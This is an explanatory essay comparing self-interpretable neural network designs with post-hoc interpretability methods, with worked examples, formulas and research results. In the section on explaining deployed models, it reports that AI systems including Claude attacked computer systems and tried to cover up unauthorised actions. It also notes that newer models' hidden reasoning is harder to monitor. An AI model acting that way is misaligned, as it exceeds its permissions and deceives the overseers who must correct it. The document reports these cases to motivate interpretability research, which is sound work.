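# Open challenges in self-interpretable neural networks: scale, definitions and human understanding

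## What self-interpretable neural networks are and how they explain themselves

A self-interpretable neural network is built or trained to produce explanations from its own computation along with its predictions. An ordinary neural network gives only the prediction. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a bird photograph, through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output, such as the bird's species. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which the network learns from examples rather than getting them from a programmer. Anyone with access to the model can read the weights, but they explain almost nothing about how it reaches a prediction.

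The usual way to explain a neural network is to leave the trained network unchanged and run a separate method on it, which produces a post-hoc explanation. The designer of a self-interpretable network instead restricts the network beforehand, so that some of the quantities it computes on the way to an answer mean something to a person. Papers also call such networks inherently interpretable, intrinsically interpretable, ante-hoc or explainable by design.

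Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, require a network to produce its explanation together with its prediction and to be differentiable throughout. Differentiability allows the standard training procedure, which adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, to work on the whole network. An ordinary decision tree is easy to read but fails this second requirement. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use a causal test in which the interpretable parts must lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. This rules out a network with a separate module that generates plausible explanations alongside its predictions, because removing the module would leave every prediction unchanged. Other formal definitions exist, but these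 two are enough to classify most designs.

### One photograph, explained both ways

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it computed a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a stored red-bellied woodpecker head, and 4.392 between the wing and a stored wing. It added up weighted similarity scores for each species and chose the species with the highest total. These scores, weights and totals are the explanation, and nobody has to compute them afterwards because the network used them to classify the bird.

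Now give the same photograph to an ordinary image network and explain the answer with LIME, a post-hoc method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME cuts the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "red-bellied woodpecker" each time. Then it fits a simple weighted sum that predicts this probability from which patches are visible, and gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

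L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the picture x, and Ω penalises complexity. For images Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten patches. The output is a picture with, perhaps, the head and a wing lit up.

The two explanations could look similar, but LIME's weights belong to g, a second model that approximates the first near one photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways this approximation can fail. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no weighted sum that fits it. And if a network labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the rule, because the tone is not in any particular patch. LIME's advantage is that it works on any classifier, including one that somebody else trained years ago, while ProtoPNet explains only its own predictions.

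### The families of design

Ji and colleagues sort self-interpretable networks into five families by the form of explanation they give: attribution, function, prototype, rule and concept.

Attribution designs split the prediction into contributions from parts of the input. The model for all of them is linear regression, where each feature has a fixed coefficient and anyone can read off what it added. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the sum and let everything in it vary with the input:

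f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present, and θᵢ(x) is how much that concept counts for this input. A concept is a unit of meaning that a person recognises. Neural networks compute both hᵢ(x) and θᵢ(x). The explanation is the list of k pairs, and k should be small enough for someone to read the list.

The formula on its own buys nothing, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out. Set every h to 1, and the θs can be any neural network whatsoever. So they add a penalty during training, the size of

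∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)

in which ∇f(x) is the change in the output when the input moves slightly and Jₕ(x) is the change in the concepts. When the penalty is near zero, θ behaves like a set of ordinary coefficients in the neighbourhood of x: raise a concept a little, and the output moves by about as much as its coefficient predicts. The concepts still need names. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers looked at the training images that most activated one learned concept and concluded that it seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, mostly from sevens.

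Neural additive models are stricter. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give each input feature a small network of its own and add up the results:

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant, and g is a fixed conversion, for example from a probability to an unbounded score. Each fᵢ depends on a single number, so it can be plotted as a curve, and together the curves show exactly what the model computes. In a model of Californian house prices, the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. The additive form reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. On predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive model scored 0.830 against 0.832 for an unrestricted network (higher is better). On the house prices, its error was 0.562 against 0.492. This larger loss is unsurprising, since the model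 uses the same longitude curve at every latitude. Designers can add terms for pairs of features, then triples, but the number of terms grows exponentially and soon there are too many to plot on a single page.

Function designs make the individual steps of the computation readable as mathematics. The best-known case is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) describes the contrast with a standard network, which has one number on each connection and a non-linear function at each node. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a learned one-variable function φ on each connection, and its nodes only add:

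xⱼ(next layer) = φ₁ⱼ(x₁) + φ₂ⱼ(x₂) + … + φₙⱼ(xₙ)

Each φ is a curve that can be plotted. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with one layer and one output has the form of a neural additive model, so the families overlap, and Gao and colleagues group self-explaining networks, additive models and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks under one heading. With several layers, the network becomes curves of sums of curves, which are much harder to understand.

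Other function designs aim to produce an explicit formula. One that Ji and colleagues describe takes logarithms of its inputs, combines them linearly and exponentiates the result, which gives a product of powers of the inputs. For example, exp(log q₁ + log q₂ − 2 log r) equals q₁q₂/r², which is Coulomb's law of electric force up to a constant. The network can recover this formula from data.

ProtoPNet, from the woodpecker example, belongs to the prototype family. A standard image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures the distance d between the prototype and every cell of the grid, converts it into a similarity

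log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

with ε a tiny constant, and keeps the highest value. A perfect match scores very high and a distant one close to zero. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, 2,000 such scores go into the final weighted sum.

Chen and colleagues train this network in stages. First they fit the feature extractor and the prototypes together, with penalties that draw each training image towards some prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. Then they replace each prototype with the feature vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the right species, so the network can show that patch as a picture of the prototype. Last, they adjust the final weights and push the negative ones towards zero, so that the network classifies a bird as a sparrow more because it looks like sparrows than because it doesn't look like gulls. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage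 points below that of the same image network without prototypes, and it was higher for two of the six networks they tried. However, the network compares feature vectors, and patches with similar vectors may not look alike to a person.

Rule designs build logic into the network. Ordinary logic can't be trained through small adjustments because its values jump between 0 and 1. So designers let truth take any value from 0 to 1 and replace the operators with smooth formulas. In one common version, "x and y" becomes x·y, "x or y" becomes x + y − x·y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. If a network gives "has a crest" the value 0.9 and "has a black face" the value 0.2, the rule "crest and not black face" comes to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In long rules, multiplying enough numbers below 1 shrinks both the result and the training signal to almost nothing. Later designs use logarithms to turn the products into sums.

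Neural trees soften the decision tree in the same way. Each branching point sends the input down all its branches, with a probability for each, and the tree's output is the average of the leaves' outputs, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. If a photograph reaches a leaf that gives "cardinal" a 0.9 chance with probability 0.7, and a leaf that gives it a 0.2 chance with probability 0.3, the tree returns 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Some designs follow only the most likely branch when they make a prediction, so the reader has one path to check. Others combine methods, such as trees that branch by comparing the input with prototypes.

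### A concept bottleneck with numbers

Concept-based networks have had the most influence on attempts to scale up self-interpretable networks. Their standard design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). The network predicts f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into a short list of named concepts and f turns those concepts into the label. The list is called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the input.

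For birds they used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They took a standard image network, resized one layer to 112 units, penalised each unit for disagreeing with its attribute, and put a single linear layer on top. They trained it in three ways:

- Independent training fits f on the true concepts and g separately.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on the concepts that g predicts.
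- Joint training fits both at once, with a setting λ for how much the concepts matter relative to the label.

The network misclassified 24.0% of birds with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for the same network without concept training. The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy on birds, but it did not on knee X-rays, where the network used ten clinical concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. There, the joint and sequential versions were slightly more accurate than the standard model.

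A toy example with invented numbers uses three concepts (red plumage, a crest and a black face) to distinguish two species, the northern cardinal and the summer tanager. The males of both species are red, but only the cardinal has a crest and a black face. Suppose the photograph shows a cardinal with its crest flat and its face in shadow.

| Concept | Value predicted from the photograph | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
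|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Crest | 0.1 | 3 | −2 |
| Black face | 0.3 | 2 | −1 |

The cardinal's score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.8. The tanager's is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.2. After the usual conversion into probabilities, the model predicts a tanager with 60% confidence. The table is the explanation. A birdwatcher sees that the crest value in it is wrong and changes 0.1 to 1. The scores become 4.5 for the cardinal and 0.4 for the tanager, and the model now predicts a cardinal with 98% confidence, without any retraining.

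The birdwatcher's correction, which changes a number in the model, is an example of an intervention. An intervention changes an input or an internal variable to see how the output changes. Such corrections also helped in real experiments. On the knee X-rays, replacing two concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. However, Koh and colleagues simulated the person making the corrections by copying the right values from the dataset's labels. They call the bird results optimistic, since real experts also make mistakes about concepts.

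Three concepts can't distinguish many birds, and even 112 leave things out. One remedy is to add a side path that carries information from the photograph straight to the label, bypassing the concepts. The part of a prediction that comes through this path is called the residual. Suppose that in the toy model the residual adds 8 to the tanager's score, perhaps because of the foliage behind the bird. The tanager then leads 10.2 to 1.8 before the correction and 8.4 to 4.5 after it. If the birdwatcher also changes the black face from 0.3 to 1, the tanager still leads, 7.7 to 5.9. The table now describes the bird correctly but doesn't show the reason for the error. Koh and colleagues anticipated this drawback. The side path may carry its own information about a concept, so nobody can cleanly change that concept alone. Gao and colleagues still count such hybrids as intrinsically interpretable, as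 designs that give up part of the match between explanation and computation to gain capability.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model's output depends on, while plausibility is the degree to which it looks convincing to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two should be kept separate. They describe a hypothetical text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because they would soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation. Yet the highlights have no connection with how the classifier reached its answer.

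By this standard, the toy bottleneck without a residual is faithful in its step from concepts to species, because anyone can redo the sum and get the model's answer. The table does not explain the step from pixels to "crest: 0.1", which an ordinary opaque network computes. The crest unit may also carry information that its name does not describe, a fault known as concept leakage.

The term "self-interpretable" describes a network's design, and whether its explanations are faithful still needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg think built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Their example is attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to the words of a text as the network processes it. Researchers had treated these weights as an explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they matched what the predictions depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness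 is probably out of reach for any method, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs.

### What the surveys leave open

Ji and colleagues end by proposing four research directions: common benchmarks for explanations, hybrids of the five families, networks that handle several kinds of data at once, and combinations with large language models, including self-interpretable language models. Gao and colleagues, who cover only language models, list five challenges: defining and evaluating interpretability, keeping models expressive under interpretability constraints, scaling to billions of parameters, training efficiently and stably, and combining built-in interpretability with post-hoc analysis.

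Many of these problems are problems of scale. The designs above work on 200 bird species, ten signs of arthritis or a table of house prices. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, and nobody has a list of 112 attributes that covers all those tasks. Gao and colleagues report that researchers have tested most intrinsically interpretable language architectures only at small or moderate size, and they worry about expressiveness and training cost at larger sizes.

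Both surveys also call for better evaluation, a problem that stems from disagreement over what counts as an explanation. Ji and colleagues object that current measures mostly cover only one dimension, either faithfulness or stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations). Gao and colleagues criticize indirect measures such as how few connections a model uses, because a model with few connections can still have units that each represent several things. Until researchers reach some agreement, a larger model that passes one group's test may fail another's. The call for post-hoc tools is also partly about evaluation, because these tools are one way to check a built-in explanation from outside.

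Neither list gives human understanding its own heading. Both surveys cover it under evaluation, one through user studies and ratings of trust, and the other in a remark that the usual measures do not reliably reflect what people can interpret. It needs separate treatment because it requires a different kind of evidence from faithfulness. An additive model with a thousand curves would be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone would read them all. Only a study with people can settle whether an explanation helps them, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since they would not need one if they already understood the model.

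## The case for building explanations into the model

Courts, hospitals and banks use machine learning to help decide who gets bail, treatment or a loan. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that they should use interpretable models for these decisions instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

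### An imitation must be wrong somewhere

Many post-hoc explanations, like LIME's weighted sum, approximate the model they explain. Rudin points out that the approximation can't be perfect, since a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. When an approximation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, users generally can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

A model that imitates another can match its every output and still rely on different features. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that uses only age and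 criminal history.

This argument works best against explanations that stand in for a whole model. An explanation of one component can be true even if it leaves out nearly everything else, a point that researchers who work on post-hoc explanations make in their replies.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Many people accept black boxes because they assume that simpler models predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past arrests. She compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who fits one of three rules:

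- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences

The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The long form is also prone to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is weak evidence about complexity, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. A better test is a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of model on the competition data. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time and boosted decision trees 72.3%. An interpretable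 additive model scored 73.8%, and a single decision tree with seven leaves scored about 72%. These gaps are no larger than the variation between test samples, so none of these four is clearly more accurate than the others.

Interpretability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and fixing them.

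### Many equally good models

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

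R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the best model in F, and θ is how much extra error the user will accept. If this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains an interpretable model.

Suppose the distance between two models is how much their predictions differ, and every model in a complex class has a simple model within distance δ. Then any ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set of the complex class contains a simple model, because the ball's centre is a complex model. Balls that don't overlap contain different simple models, so if four fit, at least four simple models have nearly the best accuracy.

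Rudin and colleagues argue that the set of near-best models can be large because of noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs don't fully determine. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after release. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so flexible models overfit. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models is close to the best. In all 52 datasets that Semenova and colleagues tried, allowing deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials reduced the training error until it levelled off.

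### Why the argument weakens for images and text

The last step, from many good models to an interpretable one, requires noisy outcomes and a simple class of models that closely approximates the complex class. People must also be able to read the models in the simple class. Even then, the argument shows only that a good interpretable model exists, and finding it can be computationally very hard.

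Rudin limits the claim. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) calls computer vision and language "non-noisy" problems, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. She says the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems, and that extremely complex neural networks dominate both fields. Rudin and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a complicated function determines every label exactly, so very few models come close to the best, and a simple one is unlikely to be among them. This case also strengthens the objection to post-hoc imitation, because a black box is itself a complicated function without noise. Anyone who imitates it has to trade simplicity against accuracy, even if a simple model would have fitted the original data well.

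Language is hard to class as non-noisy, because a language model learns to predict the next word and many words can follow the same sentence. But noise leads people to choose simpler models only when they have too little data to avoid overfitting, and developers train large language models on a trillion words or more. The other assumption looks even weaker for language, because nobody has a short list of rules, or a sum of readable curves, whose predictions come close to a large language model's. Images have a similar problem. A single pixel means nothing, so a model that uses only a few pixels is no easier to understand.

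*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Rudin's group, argues that image networks have Rashomon sets too, because some interpretable versions match the accuracy of unrestricted ones. The bird classifier ProtoPNet came close to matching it. These results are encouraging, but ProtoPNet is less interpretable than a seven-leaf tree because its feature extractor is still opaque. Researchers also had to build each network to learn how accurate it would be, so for images and text they have to measure the loss of accuracy separately for each design.

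### When explainers disagree

Rudin mostly recommends small models for tables of data. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, expect people to keep using large neural networks and call for interpretable neural architectures instead. They want explanations that arrive within seconds, reflect the network's decision process, suggest an action, make sense to people outside computer science, and stay consistent across similar cases. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their viewpoint in 2025.

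Swamy and colleagues' main evidence against post-hoc methods is that the methods contradict each other. They summarise three studies, one of them their own, which together covered more than 50 explanation methods on data from criminal justice, healthcare and education. The studies found "strong, systematic disagreement" between methods applied to the same predictions of the same model. If a network predicts that a student will fail a course, for example, one method might rank missed quizzes as the most important factor and another might rank late logins first, and a teacher would act differently on each. There is usually no correct explanation to check them against. Swamy and colleagues also report that people tend to prefer the explanation that fits what they already believed, so asking experts doesn't settle the disagreement.

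Two explainers can disagree and both be correct if they measure different things. A counterfactual method, for example, looks for a small change that would reverse the prediction, while LIME does not. But because explainers disagree, a hospital or school shouldn't pick one and treat its output as the reason for a decision, which Swamy and colleagues say is common practice.

One proposed design, InterpretCC, chooses a few groups of features for each input and passes only those groups to small specialised networks. The other groups can't affect what these networks compute, although the part that chooses the groups still needs the whole input.

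### Structure that training never created

Guide Labs, a company that builds a language model with named concepts inside it, makes a more general argument. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, start from the standard training loss:

−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th word or word fragment in a text of length N, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. Training rewards only lowering this loss. It doesn't reward having parts that mean something to people, responding sensibly when part of the input is missing, or accurately stating the reasons for an output in words. Post-hoc methods assume that the model has at least one of these properties. Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, compares the practice to "reading tea leaves". Adebayo runs Guide Labs, so he has a commercial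 interest in the conclusion.

Meaningful parts might help a model predict text, so training could produce them even if no one designs for them. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether explanations need to be built into the model. The argument for building them in depends on how well post-hoc methods work in practice.

#### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations, for example to detect whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Madsen and colleagues argue that the network may never use it.

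*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on BERT, a language network, with random weights. A simple probe on its activations predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, and the probe can learn from those differences. The title compares this result to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" responses because they hadn't corrected for running many tests.

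#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction, and most of the z values are zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate a direction, give the direction a name such as "legal terminology", and call it a feature. Madsen and colleagues cite two findings to object that the directions only have to reconstruct x, so the model may not use them as units in its computation.

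First, the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

Later work makes this look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model, with about 16,000 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to things like punctuation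 and word fragments, and they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, even though each run divided it up differently. Paulo and Belrose's result still rules out treating one dictionary as the full list of what a model represents, but it doesn't show that the important features are arbitrary.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions partly fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, on whether another language model could describe their features. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding single features that match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's answers.

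Guide Labs oversimplifies when it presents this as random autoencoders matching trained ones. The closest match came from a version whose directions start at random but can turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, so they are partly learned. Versions with completely fixed directions did much worse on some tests. One explained 58% of the variation in the activations, against 85% for the ordinary version, and another scored 0.57 to 0.62 on targeted edits, against 0.72 to 0.74.

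Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs". That seems right to me, because good scores on these tests can't show whether an autoencoder has found the model's real features.

#### Gradients and perturbations

Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. People usually want to know what would happen if the input were absent, and the two can differ a lot. For example, a spam filter's score might rise with each suspicious word until it reaches a maximum after three. In an email with ten such words, a slight change to any of them doesn't affect the score, so every gradient is zero, yet deleting all ten would change the verdict. Madsen and colleagues note that gradients are a good guide only if the model behaves almost linearly over the change being considered, which ordinary training doesn't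 encourage.

Adebayo replaced the last layer of an image classifier with random weights and ran fifteen attribution methods, which mark the parts of a picture that matter most. Many of the resulting maps still looked plausible. A likely reason, according to Rudin, is that such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

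Perturbation methods remove parts of the input and must fill the gap with something, such as a grey patch, a zero or a random word. If the training data had no such inputs, the model's output may change more because the replacement is unfamiliar than because the removed part was important. Guide Labs addresses this by hiding random words throughout training, so that the model learns to handle missing words. This is a fairly direct fix, and it requires control over training.

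#### Written chains of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies in which the written steps didn't match what produced the answer, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes such explanations as often unfaithful. Unlike a probe, this chain of thought is at least part of the computation, because the model's earlier words are input for its later ones. But the answer may depend on those words in ways their meaning doesn't suggest, and the standard training loss doesn't penalise this.

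### The Rashomon effect as an argument against post-hoc methods

Madsen and colleagues also use the Rashomon effect, but differently from Rudin. They argue that even a perfect post-hoc explanation describes only the model that one training run produced, and an equally accurate model might work differently. These differences can be large. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an outside estimate of each applicant's risk in the FICO data, error rose by 18% for the boosted trees but only 1% for the additive model.

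This matters more to someone who wants to learn what causes loan defaults than to an applicant who wants to know why the bank's model turned them down. Interpretable models have the same problem, since the additive model is only one of many that fit. Guide Labs tries to limit it by fixing the list of concepts, the meaning of "missing" and the formula for adding up contributions before training. Explanations from two training runs would then use the same terms, but they could still give the same concept different weights.

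*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares much of this diagnosis and extends it to methods that intervene on a network's internal parts. Large networks often have several routes to the same output, so researchers can find several incompatible explanations that all pass their tests. But the paper proposes better statistics rather than a new architecture, so its remedy works on existing models. It recommends that researchers state which question an explanation answers, report their uncertainty, and run the same method on a randomised copy of the network. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

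## The case for explaining models after training

Post-hoc tools work on models as they are, which matters when no self-interpretable model can replace them. Rudin can advise a court to use three rules instead of a black box, but no self-interpretable network matches Claude or GPT, which AI companies train for capability. For example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, a post-hoc tool, with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already put into production.

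The need to explain a trained model is greatest when it does something wrong in deployment. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To find out why, investigators have to examine the model that did it. In this case, the Rashomon effect is a reason not to replace the model, because a self-interpretable model trained afterwards might score just as well on every test and still work differently inside.

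Investigators could also read a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Concepts nobody would have listed

A concept bottleneck can only use the concepts its designers thought of. Researchers who don't constrain the architecture expect a trained model to learn concepts that its designers didn't think of, and sometimes these matter.

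Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated with a tool that translates a model's activations into text. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, V, receives the activations h from one layer and writes a short description of them. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average of

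‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so V learns to write descriptions that contain what R needs. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

For a prompt that Claude had answered in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the prompt's mention of vodka to champagne. The descriptions helped them find faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. A designer listing concepts in advance would be unlikely to include "secretly a native Russian speaker".

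This objection is strongest against models that use a fixed list of concepts. ProtoPNet and self-explaining networks instead learn their prototypes or concepts from the training data, and a residual can carry whatever a fixed list omits.

### How interventions answer the charge of correlation

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To rule this out, researchers change an internal part and watch the output.

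Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this with neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers. They used gradients to find the neurons that mattered for a task and then intervened on them. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Given Dallas, for instance, it can infer Texas and then answer Austin. They found small groups of neurons that handled the step from city to state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the answer, which shows that the neurons affected the answer and weren't just correlated with it.

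Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their text descriptions in a similar way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description suggested that Claude was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions and took the difference Δ. They then changed Claude's own activations h at the line break to

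h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Still, this is evidence that the description had picked up something Claude used to write the rhyme.

Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Parts of a random network also affect its output, so an intervention can show that a part matters without showing that the researcher has described it correctly. To show that, the description has to predict the intervention's effect, as "mouse" did in the couplet.

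### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Researchers redesigned networks partly because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. A well-known neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts. On this view, researchers had to either separate the concepts with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, or train a network that keeps them separate.

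*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A neuron in a smaller version might respond to cars in general, while a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

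Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audits treated each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used a different model and test. The new figures depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". An auditor who sees only the finished neuron might count two jobs, while one who has watched it develop would probably count one.

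Researchers at Anthropic avoided some of this difficulty by looking at what neurons do to the output. In a language model, each neuron adds

a(x) · w

to a running total that the layers pass along. The activation a(x) changes with the input x, but the direction w is fixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read each direction with a tool called the J-lens and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

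One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why the choice of test matters. It adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel writer John. The neuron appears to mix two unrelated subjects if judged by the texts that activate it, but its contribution is the same in both cases. The J-lens has its own errors, however. It estimates how a change in one layer affects the output by averaging gradients over many text positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average.

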